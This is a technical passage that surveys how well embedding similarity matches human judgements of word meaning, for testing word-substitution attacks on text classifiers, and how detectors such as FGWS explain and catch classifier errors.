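In a free-association experiment, people see a cue word and write the first related word that comes to mind. The University of South Florida norms cover about 5,000 cues and 72,000 cue-answer pairs, and the newer Small World of Words covers more than 12,000 English cues. The strength of an association is the share of people who gave that answer. Strongly associated words tend to be similar. Across the Florida pairs, association strength correlated at 0.65 with closeness in WordNet. But more than a tenth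 of the pairs scored below 0.25 out of 1 for closeness, including "refrigerator" and "food", and "wiggle" and "giggle", which have little in common except their sound.

A different method avoids rating scales by showing people three things and asking which is the odd one out. The largest collection of this kind has 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Those objects can form about a billion different triplets, so the researchers behind it fitted an embedding to the choices they had. If sᵢⱼ is the dot product of the vectors for objects i and j, the probability that people leave out k is

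e^sᵢⱼ / (e^sᵢⱼ + e^sᵢₖ + e^sⱼₖ)

This is the same softmax that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Researchers can fit it to human judgements alone to get an embedding, then compare that embedding with one made from a model's answers.

### Antonyms

Opposites such as "expensive" and "cheap" get similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. The cosine combines every coordinate, so what the two words share outweighs the one respect in which they are opposites. People who rate similarity seem to concentrate on that difference instead.

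In 2023 researchers measured how much antonyms lower the correlation between embedding cosines and human ratings of verb pairs. They used ConceptNet embeddings, which combine text with knowledge that people have recorded about words, and marked the antonyms by hand in three sets of rated pairs. Only about a tenth of the pairs were antonyms or near-antonyms, but removing them raised Spearman's correlation from 0.57 to 0.68 on the largest set, from 0.53 to 0.71 on the SimLex-999 verbs, and from 0.67 to 0.75 on the third. The antonyms had low human ratings but moderate to high cosines. Negative cosines were rare, close to zero, and mostly between unrelated words.

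One response is to push antonyms apart, as counter-fitting does. An attack that swaps words with a high cosine similarity can replace "expensive" with "cheap", which changes the meaning of a review however well the embedding represents both words. One can argue that the embedding isn't at fault, because the two words have a great deal in common and a cosine shouldn't be expected to behave like a human rating. That may be right as a view of word meaning, but it doesn't help a tester.

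### Words with several senses

People take "bank" to mean a riverside when it appears beside "river" and a business when it appears beside "loan", but a static embedding has one vector for both meanings. The same 2023 work tested the effect of context with ERNIE, a network that produces contextual embeddings. The researchers compared ERNIE's vector for a verb on its own with the average of the verb's vectors in example sentences. With the antonyms removed, sentences from Wikipedia raised the correlation with human ratings by 5 percentage points, and example sentences from a dictionary raised it by 12. Sorting the dictionary sentences by sense and using the two most similar senses raised it by 13. The gain was nearly twice as large for the verbs with the most senses as for those with the fewest.

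These results suggest that people look for the senses in which two words are closest. Consistent with this, Hill and colleagues observe that the WordNet measures that best predict human ratings use the shortest distance between any sense of one word and any sense of the other. People therefore rate isolated pairs generously. They give "recommend" and "urge" credit for the sense the words share, even though a given review may use "recommend" in a different sense. This fits Hauser and colleagues' finding that people rated WordNet replacements lower in context than as isolated pairs.

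### Direction

In the Florida norms, 46% of people who saw "quart" answered "milk". Surely far fewer would answer "quart" to "milk". A cosine cannot express this asymmetry, because cos(v, w) always equals cos(w, v). *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists the symmetry of cosines among the reasons they do not reliably indicate human associations. Rankings of neighbours can recover some of the difference. "Milk" could be the nearest neighbour of "quart" while hundreds of words are closer to "milk" than "quart" is.

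Replacing one word with another can also keep a sentence true when the reverse replacement might not. If "they adopted a terrier" is true, so is "they adopted a dog", but a dog they adopted might not be a terrier. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a threshold on it has to allow both replacements or neither.

### Whether the cosine is arbitrary

A more basic objection is that training may not determine the cosines at all. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied models that recommend items to users. Such a model learns a vector for each user and item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors.

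Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first number in every item vector by 3 and divide the first number in every user vector by 3, the changes cancel in every dot product and all the predictions stay the same. But the items are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Doing the same to the second number instead gives (1, 3) and (1, −3), with a cosine of −0.8. All three models are equally accurate, but judged by cosine, the two items are unrelated in the first, similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third.

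The penalty that training uses to discourage large numbers determines whether this freedom remains. Steck and colleagues prove that a penalty on the combined predictions leaves the scaling arbitrary. Separate penalties on the user and item vectors fix the vectors except for rotations, which do not affect cosines. The paper does not establish whether these fixed cosines match meaning. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks because different layers can have different penalties, but they do not demonstrate any.

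Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to the training. Bouhsine argues that if training forces every item vector to have length 1, coordinates can't be stretched arbitrarily, because stretching would change the lengths. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions. The proof has a gap, since stretching one coordinate and shrinking another can leave some vectors at length 1. For example, if the two items above are first shortened to length 1, multiplying their first numbers by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With thousands of vectors pointing in varied directions, though, no such stretch would keep them all at length 1, so the conclusion should hold in practice.

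Word2vec and GloVe also learn from dot products, so the objection could apply to them. Their cosines can't be wholly arbitrary, since they agree with human ratings to a useful degree. But the formula for the cosine doesn't guarantee that agreement, so it should be measured for each set of embeddings. Counter-fitting has an advantage here because its loss function uses cosines directly, although the vectors it starts from were not trained that way.

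### Predicting what people associate

Song and colleagues compared static embeddings, networks such as BERT, and prompted language models on five association tasks. They used cosines for the first two and asked the language models directly. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common human answer.

| Task | Items | Best static embedding | BERT, word alone | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
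| Choose the most common associate from three words | 11,431 | 83.3% | 58.3% | 86.8% |
| Find it without options | 11,431 | 5.8% | 3.2% | 35.6% |
| Find the word that links five cues | 3,650 | 24.1% | 5.5% | 35.5% |
| Choose the most related pair among three words | 200 | 69.0% | 44.0% | 62.0% |
| The same, with distantly related words | 100 | 66.0% | 36.0% | 63.0% |

(The BERT column is for the smaller of two versions. For the two tasks without options, the embeddings had to choose from 101,607 words.)

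The paper concludes that neither static embeddings nor prompted models are human-like on all five tasks. The figures do not quite establish this, because they include no score for an individual person. Given "fear", "guest" and "price", people most often paired "fear" with "price", but only 42.5% did so. A typical person would therefore fail this item more often than not, and a score of 66% on the last task might match or exceed a person's.

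The ranking of the models is also unstable. On the fourth task, adding worked examples and fuller instructions to the prompt raised the language model DeepSeek-V3's score from about 51% to 75%, above every static embedding. BERT's low scores come from its last layer, and earlier work had found that middle layers represent word meaning better. We can safely conclude only that a newer network doesn't automatically give better vectors for isolated words.

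The correct answers in the first two tasks come from free association, where "milk" is a good answer to "quart", so a model could do well on both tasks and still be a poor source of synonyms. Song and colleagues nonetheless describe the tasks as tests of similarity, giving the example of "receive" as the top answer to "accept".

### Three-way choices and rated dimensions

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used the odd-one-out data to compare 77 open models with people. They picked 128 of the objects, including "lion", "banjo" and "waffle", and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used the answers to build an embedding for each model, then rotated, shifted and scaled it to fit the human one as closely as possible. The score,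 R², is the share of the variation in the human embedding that the model's embedding accounts for.

Scores ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J, a model from 2021, to 0.492 for a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The best predictor of a model's score was instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Tuned models scored about 0.13 higher after adjustment for size and other features. The difference was much larger for some models. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.104 untuned and 0.459 tuned. But some of the gain probably comes from better answering rather than better knowledge of meaning, because a model that fails to follow the question gives nearly random answers and scores low whatever it has learned about the words. The much smaller fastText, a static embedding that needs no prompt, did notably well. Several open models scored higher than GPT-5.4.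 Words with more senses matched the human data less closely, in line with the 2023 results for verbs.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked twenty people to rate words separately instead of comparing them. The participants rated 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs, without context, on ten dimensions: perception, motor, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive. Five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, received the same definitions and rated each word five times. For each model and for people, the researchers made a ten-by-ten table of how much the ratings on each pair of dimensions differed across the words. They then compared the tables using Spearman's correlation.

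The four newer models matched the human table significantly better than GPT-3.5 did. On each dimension, every model's ratings correlated significantly with people's, except GPT-3.5's on causality. Agreement tended to rise from the weakest model to the strongest on eight dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy. The paper's best-known finding is that models differ most from people on animacy, emotion and socialness. This finding comes from a separate analysis of the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners, so it does not show that the models rated words badly on those dimensions.

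Ratings like these could show a tester how two words differ. For example, "innocent" and "naive" may have similar ratings on most dimensions but very different ratings on emotion. Hong and colleagues did not test whether such differences predict bad replacements.

### From a good score to a safe replacement

Only some of these human judgements bear on whether one word may replace another.

| Human data | Bearing on replacement |
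|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | Direct, since raters judge how close two words are to being synonyms, but it leaves the sense open |
| Multiple-choice synonym tests | Direct, but they give no credit for near-synonyms |
| Ratings on separate dimensions | Partial: a large difference is a reason to reject a replacement, but a match is not enough to accept one |
| WordSim-353 | Little, since opposites and associated words can score high |
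| Free association | Little, since the first word that comes to mind need not mean the same |
| Odd-one-out choices | Little, since they mostly group things by kind: "lion" belongs with "bear" but cannot replace it |

Even a high score on SimLex-999 is weak evidence about a substitution set, because the test only measures how well an embedding ranks pairs chosen by researchers, while the attack searches the whole vocabulary for the words with the highest cosines. TextFooler's embeddings have 76,427 words. Suppose a word has five good replacements, all with high cosines, and only one in a thousand of the other words scores equally high by mistake. The list will then contain five good words and about 76 bad ones. The same error rate in SimLex-999 would misplace about one pair and barely change ρ.

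An embedding can easily raise its overall correlation with human ratings by separating related words from unrelated ones, but an attack needs it to separate synonyms from other close neighbours. A tester can check this more directly by taking the ten or twenty nearest neighbours of each word in a sample, asking people which ones could replace the original, and reporting the share they accept. If people judge the words inside sentences, the check also tests whether the neighbours match the sense used there.

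## Comparing embeddings with human judgements of words in context

A sentence can change which words are alike by selecting one of a word's senses, as "river" and "loan" do for "bank", or by stressing some properties of a thing without changing the word's sense. Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2019), in *CoSimLex*, give butter as an example of the second. In a muffin recipe, margarine is more like butter than like olive oil, because butter and margarine are both solid. In a text about vegan cooking, margarine is more like olive oil, because butter comes from an animal. "Butter" has the same dictionary sense in both texts, so a program that always picked the right sense would still miss the difference.

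### Human data on words in sentences

Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*, introduced the Stanford Contextual Word Similarity (SCWS) dataset. It contains 2,003 pairs of words, each word in its own sentence from Wikipedia. Ten people rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10. In one pair, the first sentence describes bats inside a ruin and the second describes a cricketer who "usually bats at No. 11".

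The raters for SCWS disagreed a great deal. In *WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) found an average correlation of only 0.52 between one rater's scores and the mean of the others'. Word2vec reached 0.65, although it ignores the sentences the words appear in, so a high score on SCWS is not evidence that a model uses context. The pairs are also of little use for testing synonyms, because Huang and colleagues mostly paired a word with a broader or narrower term, a part or a whole.

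Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados built WiC (Word-in-Context) so that static embeddings would do no better than chance. Each item is a pair of sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. "Bed" has different meanings when one sentence is about the bed of a river and the other is about a bed for sleeping in, while "air" has the same meaning in "air pollution" and "let in some air". The labels come from dictionaries, with two example sentences listed under one sense counted as the same meaning. The researchers removed items whose senses were too close, because people agreed with the labels on only 57% of a sample of those. People agreed with the labels 80% of the time on the remaining items.

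For CoSimLex, Armendariz and colleagues took word pairs from SimLex-999 and found two short Wikipedia passages for each pair that each contained both words. About 27 people rated the similarity of each English pair in one passage, and a different group rated it in the other. Raters first read the passage and wrote down two words it inspired, and only then saw which pair to rate. In a pilot that marked the pair in bold from the start, raters agreed less with each other and the passage affected their ratings less, perhaps because they skipped the rest of the text.

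People rated the similarity of "water" and "ice" at 2.57 out of 10 in one passage and 8.13 in another. Ratings for "mother" and "guardian" rose from 3.94 to 7.28, but those for "inform" and "notify" rose only from 9.31 to 9.80. The difference between passages was statistically significant for 61% of the English pairs. Context probably affects ratings less in ordinary sentences, because the researchers deliberately looked for contrasting passages. They used BERT and an older contextual model to shortlist the passages, which could favour those models in later tests.

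*Evaluation of contextual embeddings on less-resourced languages* (2021), which counts 340 English pairs in CoSimLex, describes two ways to score a model. One compares its similarity scores with the human ratings in each passage. The other compares changes between passages. If people's rating of pair i changes by hᵢ and the model's score changes by mᵢ, Armendariz and colleagues calculate

(m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … + mₙhₙ) / (|m| |h|)

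This is the cosine formula again, applied to two lists of changes. A static embedding predicts no change for any pair, so it scores zero.

Lexical-substitution data come from people who replace a word in a sentence. For SemEval-2007, five people each supplied up to three words from memory for 201 target words, in ten sentences per word. For CoInCo, a larger collection from 2014, six people supplied up to five words for each of more than 15,000 targets. For the Swords dataset, Lee and colleagues instead asked people to judge ready-made candidates. These judges rejected about three quarters of the CoInCo suggestions. The number of people who suggest a word partly reflects how easily it comes to mind. Four people had offered "kid" for "man" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", but no judge would have used it. Only one had offered "district" for "zone" in a sentence about a free zone in Dubai,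 and 90% of judges accepted it.

| Data | What people see | What they decide | Bearing on a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCWS | Two words, each in its own sentence | How similar the words are | Weak: neither word has to work in the other's sentence |
| WiC | One word in two sentences | Whether the meaning is the same | Indirect: it tests whether a model separates senses |
| CoSimLex | Two words in one passage, then in another | How similar the words are there | Closer, but both words are already in the passage |
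| SemEval-2007, CoInCo | A sentence with one word marked | Which other words could replace it | Direct, but people forget many good words |
| Swords | The same, with a candidate | Whether they would use the candidate | Closest |

Swords comes closest to what a tester needs because its judges accept or reject a particular word in a particular sentence, though by a stricter standard than preserving the meaning.

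### How much the sentence adds to the score

Lee and colleagues had models rank all the Swords candidates for a word by the cosine between each candidate's vector and the original word's. The candidates include synonyms for the wrong sense, so this is close to the filtering step in an attack. Scores are higher when a model ranks the candidates that most judges accepted near the top, up to a maximum of 100. Random order scored 32.7, GloVe 49.7 and BERT 56.9. A second group of people, tested on part of the data, scored 66.2.

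BERT's contextual vectors beat static ones, but GloVe's static vectors alone achieved about 70% of BERT's gain over random order. Most of the ranking seems to come from information about the words themselves, and less from the sentence around them.

The task in WiC is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the word's static vector can't help because it is identical in both. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados classified two occurrences as having the same meaning if the cosine between their BERT vectors exceeded a threshold. This was right 65.5% of the time at best, compared with 80% for people and 50% for guessing. Even comparing the average static vector of all the words in each sentence, without treating the target word differently, was right 58.7% of the time.

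### Why cosine underrates frequent words

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, looked at which words BERT gets wrong. They averaged each word's vectors over BERT's last four layers and chose the cosine threshold that worked best on the WiC training items, which was 0.8. On other items, classifications based on this threshold matched the labels 66% of the time, about the same as before.

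They then sorted the items into ten equal groups by how often the word occurs in text like BERT's training data. In the group with the most frequent words, 54% of the pairs had the same meaning according to the human labels, but only 25% according to the cosine.

Frequent words tend to have more senses, and this could explain the gap, so Zhou and colleagues used regression to separate the possible causes. They analysed pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings separately. Frequency alone accounted for 13% of the variation in cosine among same-meaning pairs and 14% among different-meaning pairs, with more frequent words having lower cosines in both groups. The effect remained after they controlled for the number of senses, whether the word was a noun or a verb, and whether it had the same form in both sentences. They also found the effect in SCWS after controlling for the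 human ratings, including among pairs of different words.

Correcting for frequency hardly helps, though. Cosine alone explained 44.3% of the variation in the SCWS ratings, and adding frequency raised this to 44.6%. The two results are compatible because a small shift in cosine can cause many wrong answers when there is a threshold. Suppose cosines are typically 0.78 for frequent words and 0.82 for rarer ones. This difference barely changes the order of the pairs, but with a threshold of 0.8 the frequent words fail and the rarer ones pass.

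The effect matters to a tester who filters replacements with BERT's vectors, because attacks use thresholds. A single threshold will tend to reject good replacements for common words and accept replacements for rare words more easily. A separate threshold for each frequency band might help, but Zhou and colleagues did not try this. Their result also does not show that counter-fitted embeddings, which are static, have the same fault.

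They explain this by the size of the region that a word's BERT vectors from different sentences occupy. For each of 39,621 words, the researchers took ten sentences and calculated the radius of the smallest ball that contains all ten vectors. The radius rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency, with a correlation of 0.62. Because the vectors have 768 dimensions, a small increase in radius greatly increases the volume. A 1% larger radius gives about 2,084 times the volume (1.01^768).

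A case with two dimensions shows how a larger region could lower the cosine. Let the vectors of one word fill a circle of radius r, with its centre at distance d from the origin. Seen from the origin, the circle spans an angle of

2 arcsin(r / d)

Suppose that another word's vector, w, points along the edge of the circle, and that people call the two words similar when the angle between their vectors is under 10 degrees. If d is 10 and r is 2, the circle spans 23 degrees, so the similar part is 43% of it. If r is 4 and w still points along the edge, the circle spans 47 degrees and the similar part is only 21%. If the vectors are spread evenly over the angle, the word with the larger region will be more than 10 degrees from w much more often.

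The argument assumes that the larger circle still touches w, and real regions have hundreds of dimensions rather than two. Zhou and colleagues also say that the argument does not explain why a frequent word is less similar to itself across sentences. WiC compares a word with itself, so the most striking result, 54% against 25%, is still not fully explained. The size of the region accounts for 17% of the variation in cosine on WiC, which suggests that it is at most part of the cause.

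### Training on one kind of text

The topic also affects human judgements, even when people see the words without a sentence. A bear and a bull are similar as animals but opposites in financial markets. In *Context Matters*, Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019) suspected that embeddings match human judgements poorly because their training text mixes too many topics. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia articles about nature and, separately, on articles about transport. People rated the similarity of all 45 pairs among ten animals and all 45 among ten vehicles. The table gives the correlation between those ratings and the embeddings' cosine similarities.

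| Embedding | Words of training text | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, nature articles | 70 million | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Word2vec, transport articles | 50 million | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Word2vec, both | 120 million | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Word2vec, all of Wikipedia | 2 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| GloVe, web pages | 42 billion | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| BERT | 3 billion | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Adding the transport articles to the nature articles made the embedding worse for animals, even though this gave it more text. The gain from matching the articles to the subject of the words is large for animals but small for vehicles. Each group had only ten words, so the size of the gain for other subjects is unknown.

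Retraining takes a lot of resources, so Iordan and colleagues also tried to make existing embeddings more useful by weighting features that matter to people. For animal size, they subtracted the vector of each of three small animals (bird, rabbit and rat) from the vector of each of three large ones (lion, giraffe and elephant), then averaged the nine differences. This gives a direction that runs from small to large, and an animal's position along it estimates its size. They made twelve such directions for each group, including speed, danger and cuteness for animals.

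Regression then gave each feature a weight, so that differences on important features counted for more. To test the weights, the researchers left out one animal at a time, fitted the weights to the 36 pairs without it and predicted the ratings of the nine pairs with it. The weighted features predicted the ratings better than plain cosine did for every general-purpose embedding they tested, and better than the same twelve features weighted equally. When the embeddings were also trained on text about the right subject, the predictions reached more than 90% of the agreement among the human raters. But twelve weights are a lot to fit to 36 ratings, and the researchers chose the features themselves.

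A tester could apply Iordan and colleagues' method by training embeddings on film reviews and adding a direction that runs from scathing words to admiring ones. A replacement that moves far along this direction, as "riveting" to "baffling" should, would be rejected even if its cosine similarity were high. Iordan and colleagues worked only with animals and vehicles, so someone would have to check that the method works for adjectives. Training on reviews is unlikely to separate antonyms by itself, because "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts there too.

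### Words that fit and words that mean the same

As BAE's replacements showed, a word can fit a sentence without preserving its meaning. To measure the difference, Lee and colleagues collected BERT's suggestions for the Swords sentences, once with the original word hidden and once with it visible. Their score combines the share of the top ten suggestions that judges accept with the share of acceptable words that the top ten include. The score was 10.7 out of 100 with the word hidden and 15.7 with it visible. When they ignored suggestions that no judge had rated, the scores were 30.9 and 31.7. The hidden-word suggestions therefore scored lower mainly because fewer of them were on the list of candidates that judges had rated, which came from people and a thesaurus.

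Better prediction would not remove the problem, because people's own guesses also include words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 human completions. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". All five fit, but fearing a wasp is different from fearing a hive, so a model that reproduced human completions perfectly would still produce "wasp" as a replacement for "hive".

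The models that Jacobs and Grobol tested also did not closely reproduce the human answers. Jacobs and Grobol compared these answers with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of language models that predict the next word from the words before it. The best model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of people who gave each word. Words given by three quarters of people had a probability of only about 0.25. Larger models ranked the answers more like people did, but the largest one tested had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small for 2026.

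In the same study, the researchers averaged each word's contextual embeddings from Pythia over the sentences that people had completed with it, and separately over those that a model had completed with it. They then compared the word's 20 nearest neighbours in the two sets. On average, the shared neighbours made up 49.8% of all the distinct words on the two lists when the largest model completed the sentences, and 48.7% when a model with 70 million parameters did. An overlap of about 50% means that roughly 13 of the 20 neighbours are the same. All the embeddings came from the largest model, so the overlap measures whether people and models use words in similar sentences, not whether Pythia's cosines match human ratings of similarity.

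### Senses and idioms in larger models

Newer language models can answer questions about meaning directly. In *WiC is Not WSD* (September 2026), Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues gave WiC-style items to six open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Without a list of senses or a request for an explanation, the models averaged 74.9% on 20 words with clearly separate senses and 67.7% on finer distinctions from WordNet. Listing the possible senses raised these figures to 81.0% and 71.9%.

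Without the list, the models answered "different" for 69.1% of the items with clear senses, although the word had the same meaning in half of them. One model separated "club" as a social group from "club" as a body that makes decisions, while the dataset treated both as one sense. Asking the models to explain first improved accuracy on clear senses but slightly lowered it on fine ones, perhaps because it drew attention to small differences between the sentences.

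The researchers then had people check 140 of the models' apparent errors on the fine distinctions, and people sided with the model in 76. Among 120 errors on clear senses, they sided with the model in 39 and found that it had misunderstood the word in 54. The checkers read the model's explanation before judging, which may have swayed them. Still, some of the shortfall on WiC must come from the labels, and the same is probably true of the 66% for BERT's cosine. A tester who asks a model whether a word keeps its sense should state which senses count as different, or the model may reject good replacements.

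These are answers to prompts, so they do not show how well the vectors inside the models match human judgements. A model may answer correctly even if the cosine between its vectors is a poor measure of similarity in meaning.

Idioms are a harder case because the meaning belongs to the whole phrase. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several language models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or concerning each one was. Half of the sentences were altered versions that had lost the quality in question. Some of these alterations were word substitutions, such as changing "bite the bullet" to "eat the bullet". "Bite" and "eat" are close in meaning, and only someone who knows the idiom would object to the change.

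The researchers compared people and models in two ways. First, they correlated people's average ratings for each kind of sentence with the model's. Then they treated a sentence's 40 ratings as a vector, measured the distance between every two sentences, and correlated the human distances with the model's. GPT-4 had the best overall agreement on the first measure, at 0.76, but scored only 0.64 on the second. The models agreed with people more on plain and emotional sentences than on idioms and slang.

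Model size made no consistent difference. Among three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, the largest did well on sarcasm and slang, but agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. The paper describes its second measure as a comparison of representations, but the measure uses only the models' ratings, so it doesn't directly test their internal embeddings. The students were about 19 on average, and older readers might rate the slang differently. It is safest for testers to exclude words inside idioms, as Lee and colleagues did by telling their judges to reject any replacement within a fixed phrase.

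### A test of embeddings in context

A tester can find out which embedding is fit to filter replacements with a study of moderate size.

1. **Pick the sentences.** Take about 200 words from the kind of text the classifier handles, and find two sentences that use each word differently. For "recommend", these could be "I highly recommend it" and "I recommend leaving before the end".

2. **Pick the candidates.** Give each word six: a synonym for each of the two uses, an antonym, an associated word, a guess from BERT with the word hidden, and a random word. Include common and rare words of each kind. Put all six into both sentences, which makes 2,400 items.

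3. **Collect human ratings.** Have at least five people per item say whether the replacement preserves the meaning in that sentence, ignoring wrong endings. Nobody should rate the same pair in both sentences. Explain that a word can be too general: Lee and colleagues' instructions reject "liquid" for "coffee" in "We drank coffee". Like them, add the original word itself as a candidate to catch careless raters.

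4. **Calculate the similarities.** Include GloVe, counter-fitted embeddings, BERT and a larger open model. For contextual embeddings, compare the vector at the word's position before and after the replacement, one layer at a time. In a model that reads from left to right, that vector cannot reflect later words, so try the vector at the end of the sentence too. Choose the best layer and threshold on half of the words and use the other half for the results.

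5. **Measure knowledge of words and use of the sentence separately.** For the first, check how well the similarities rank the six candidates within a sentence. For the second, take the pairs that people rated clearly higher in one sentence than in the other, and count how often the embedding agrees on which. A static embedding always ties here, so it is no better than a coin toss.

6. **Break down the errors.** At the chosen threshold, count the bad replacements that pass and the good ones that fail. Report the share of wrong-sense synonyms and of antonyms that pass, and compare both kinds of error for common and rare words. Aim for about 100 items in each group.

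7. **Find the human limit.** Split the raters into two halves and score one half's average ratings against the other's, as if they came from an embedding.

Suppose an embedding ranks candidates well but does no better than chance at choosing between sentences. A tester can still use it to remove unrelated words, but not to work out that "commend" suits the first of the two sentences about recommending and "advise" suits the second.

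## Finding out why the classifier fails

Once people have rejected the altered texts whose correct label has changed, the rest are real errors by the classifier. If changing "terrible" to "horrific" makes the classifier label a bad review as good, the right repair depends on the cause. Researchers have offered four main explanations: the new words may be rare in the training data, they may be statistically tied to a different label, small shifts from several substitutions may add up, or the classifier's representation may place the original word and its replacement too far apart. These explanations overlap, and most of the evidence for them comes from all the texts an attack produced, including those that people would reject.

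### Rare replacements

Suppose "annoying" occurs a thousand times in the training reviews and "galling" three times. The classifier then has few examples from which to learn that "galling" suggests a negative review. Models such as BERT probably have less trouble with rare words than classifiers trained from scratch, because they learned about many of them during pretraining.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compares how often replaced words and their replacements occur in the training texts. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the average natural logarithm of the count fell from 6.9 for the replaced words to 4.4 for their replacements, or from roughly 990 occurrences to 80. For the genetic attack it fell from 6.5 to 3.7, or from about 670 occurrences to 40.

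They used this pattern to build a detector called FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), which works as follows.

1. Find the words in a text whose training count is below a threshold.
2. Look up each word's WordNet synonyms and nearest GloVe neighbours, and swap in the most frequent of them if it is more frequent than the word itself.
3. Classify the new version. If the probability of the label first predicted has dropped by more than a second threshold, flag the text as altered.

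They set the second threshold so that the detector flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. The table gives results for RoBERTa, which was 93.4% accurate on IMDB and 94.9% on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | How the words were replaced | Accuracy on altered texts | Accuracy after FGWS swaps | Successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Random words, random synonyms | 87.3% | 91.0% | 83.5% |
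| IMDB | Random words, most damaging synonyms | 41.5% | 85.9% | 92.0% |
| IMDB | Genetic attack | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| IMDB | PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| SST-2 | Genetic attack | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% |

On the test texts, the detector wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered IMDB reviews and 11.4% of unaltered SST-2 sentences. Applying the swaps to unaltered texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

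FGWS is a useful detector, but its success doesn't show that rarity caused the errors. In "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa's prediction switched from positive to negative. FGWS happened to restore both original words, which would undo the attack whether or not rarity had caused the error.

The first two rows of the table are a better test of the effect of rarity. Both methods choose which words to replace at random, and both lower the average log count by about the same amount, from 7.6 to 3.4 with random synonyms and to 3.6 with the most damaging ones. But RoBERTa's accuracy falls by only 6 points with random synonyms, compared with 52 with the most damaging ones, so rarity on its own does limited harm to this classifier.

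In *Less is More* (2023), Lu, Liu and colleagues also counted pairs of neighbouring words. In one sentence, an attack changed "impressed by" to "stunning by". "Stunning" is more frequent than "impressed", with a count of 22 against 6, but "stunning by" never occurs in the training texts. Across six attacks, 91% of the altered texts had a lower average count for single words than the originals, and 93.5% had a lower average count for pairs. Random synonyms also tend to be much rarer than the words they replace, so most of the drop would probably occur even if the attacks chose synonyms at random. In a separate test with random replacements, a convolutional classifier did worse when the replacements lowered the counts than when they raised them. This suggests that rarity has some effect of its own, unless the rarer words were also worse synonyms.

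The strongest evidence against rarity as the main cause comes from *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022). It reanalysed the reviews that people and programs had altered for *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, keeping only those whose sentiment had been checked and found unchanged. TextFooler's replacements were typically about 12 times rarer than the words they replaced, while people's were less than twice as rare, yet people still fooled the classifier on many reviews. The drop in frequency was also almost the same in successful and failed attempts.

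A tester can isolate rarity by comparing replacements as frequent as the original word with rarer ones. In a preliminary experiment in 2020, Mozes and colleagues found that attacks limited to equally frequent words were much weaker. But the limit also left the attacks with fewer candidates, so a fair control would randomly cut the unrestricted lists to the same length. The tester can also add training texts that contain a rare word, divided equally among the labels, and retrain the classifier. This raises the word's count without tying it to any label, so errors that disappear were probably due to rarity.

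### Words as label cues

A classifier can learn to associate a word with a label that has little to do with the word's meaning. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that a classifier repeatedly labelled business news as technology news after they inserted the word "online".

Such cues can arise by chance. If half of the training reviews are positive, a neutral word that occurs in four of them has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under only one label (2 × ½⁴). For a word in 20 reviews, the chance is about 1 in 500,000. A large vocabulary contains many rare words, so some will look like strong evidence for a label, and an attack can search for them. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, make this argument and support it with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that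 ignores word order. For each word in a review, it adds

log( P(word | positive) / P(word | negative) )

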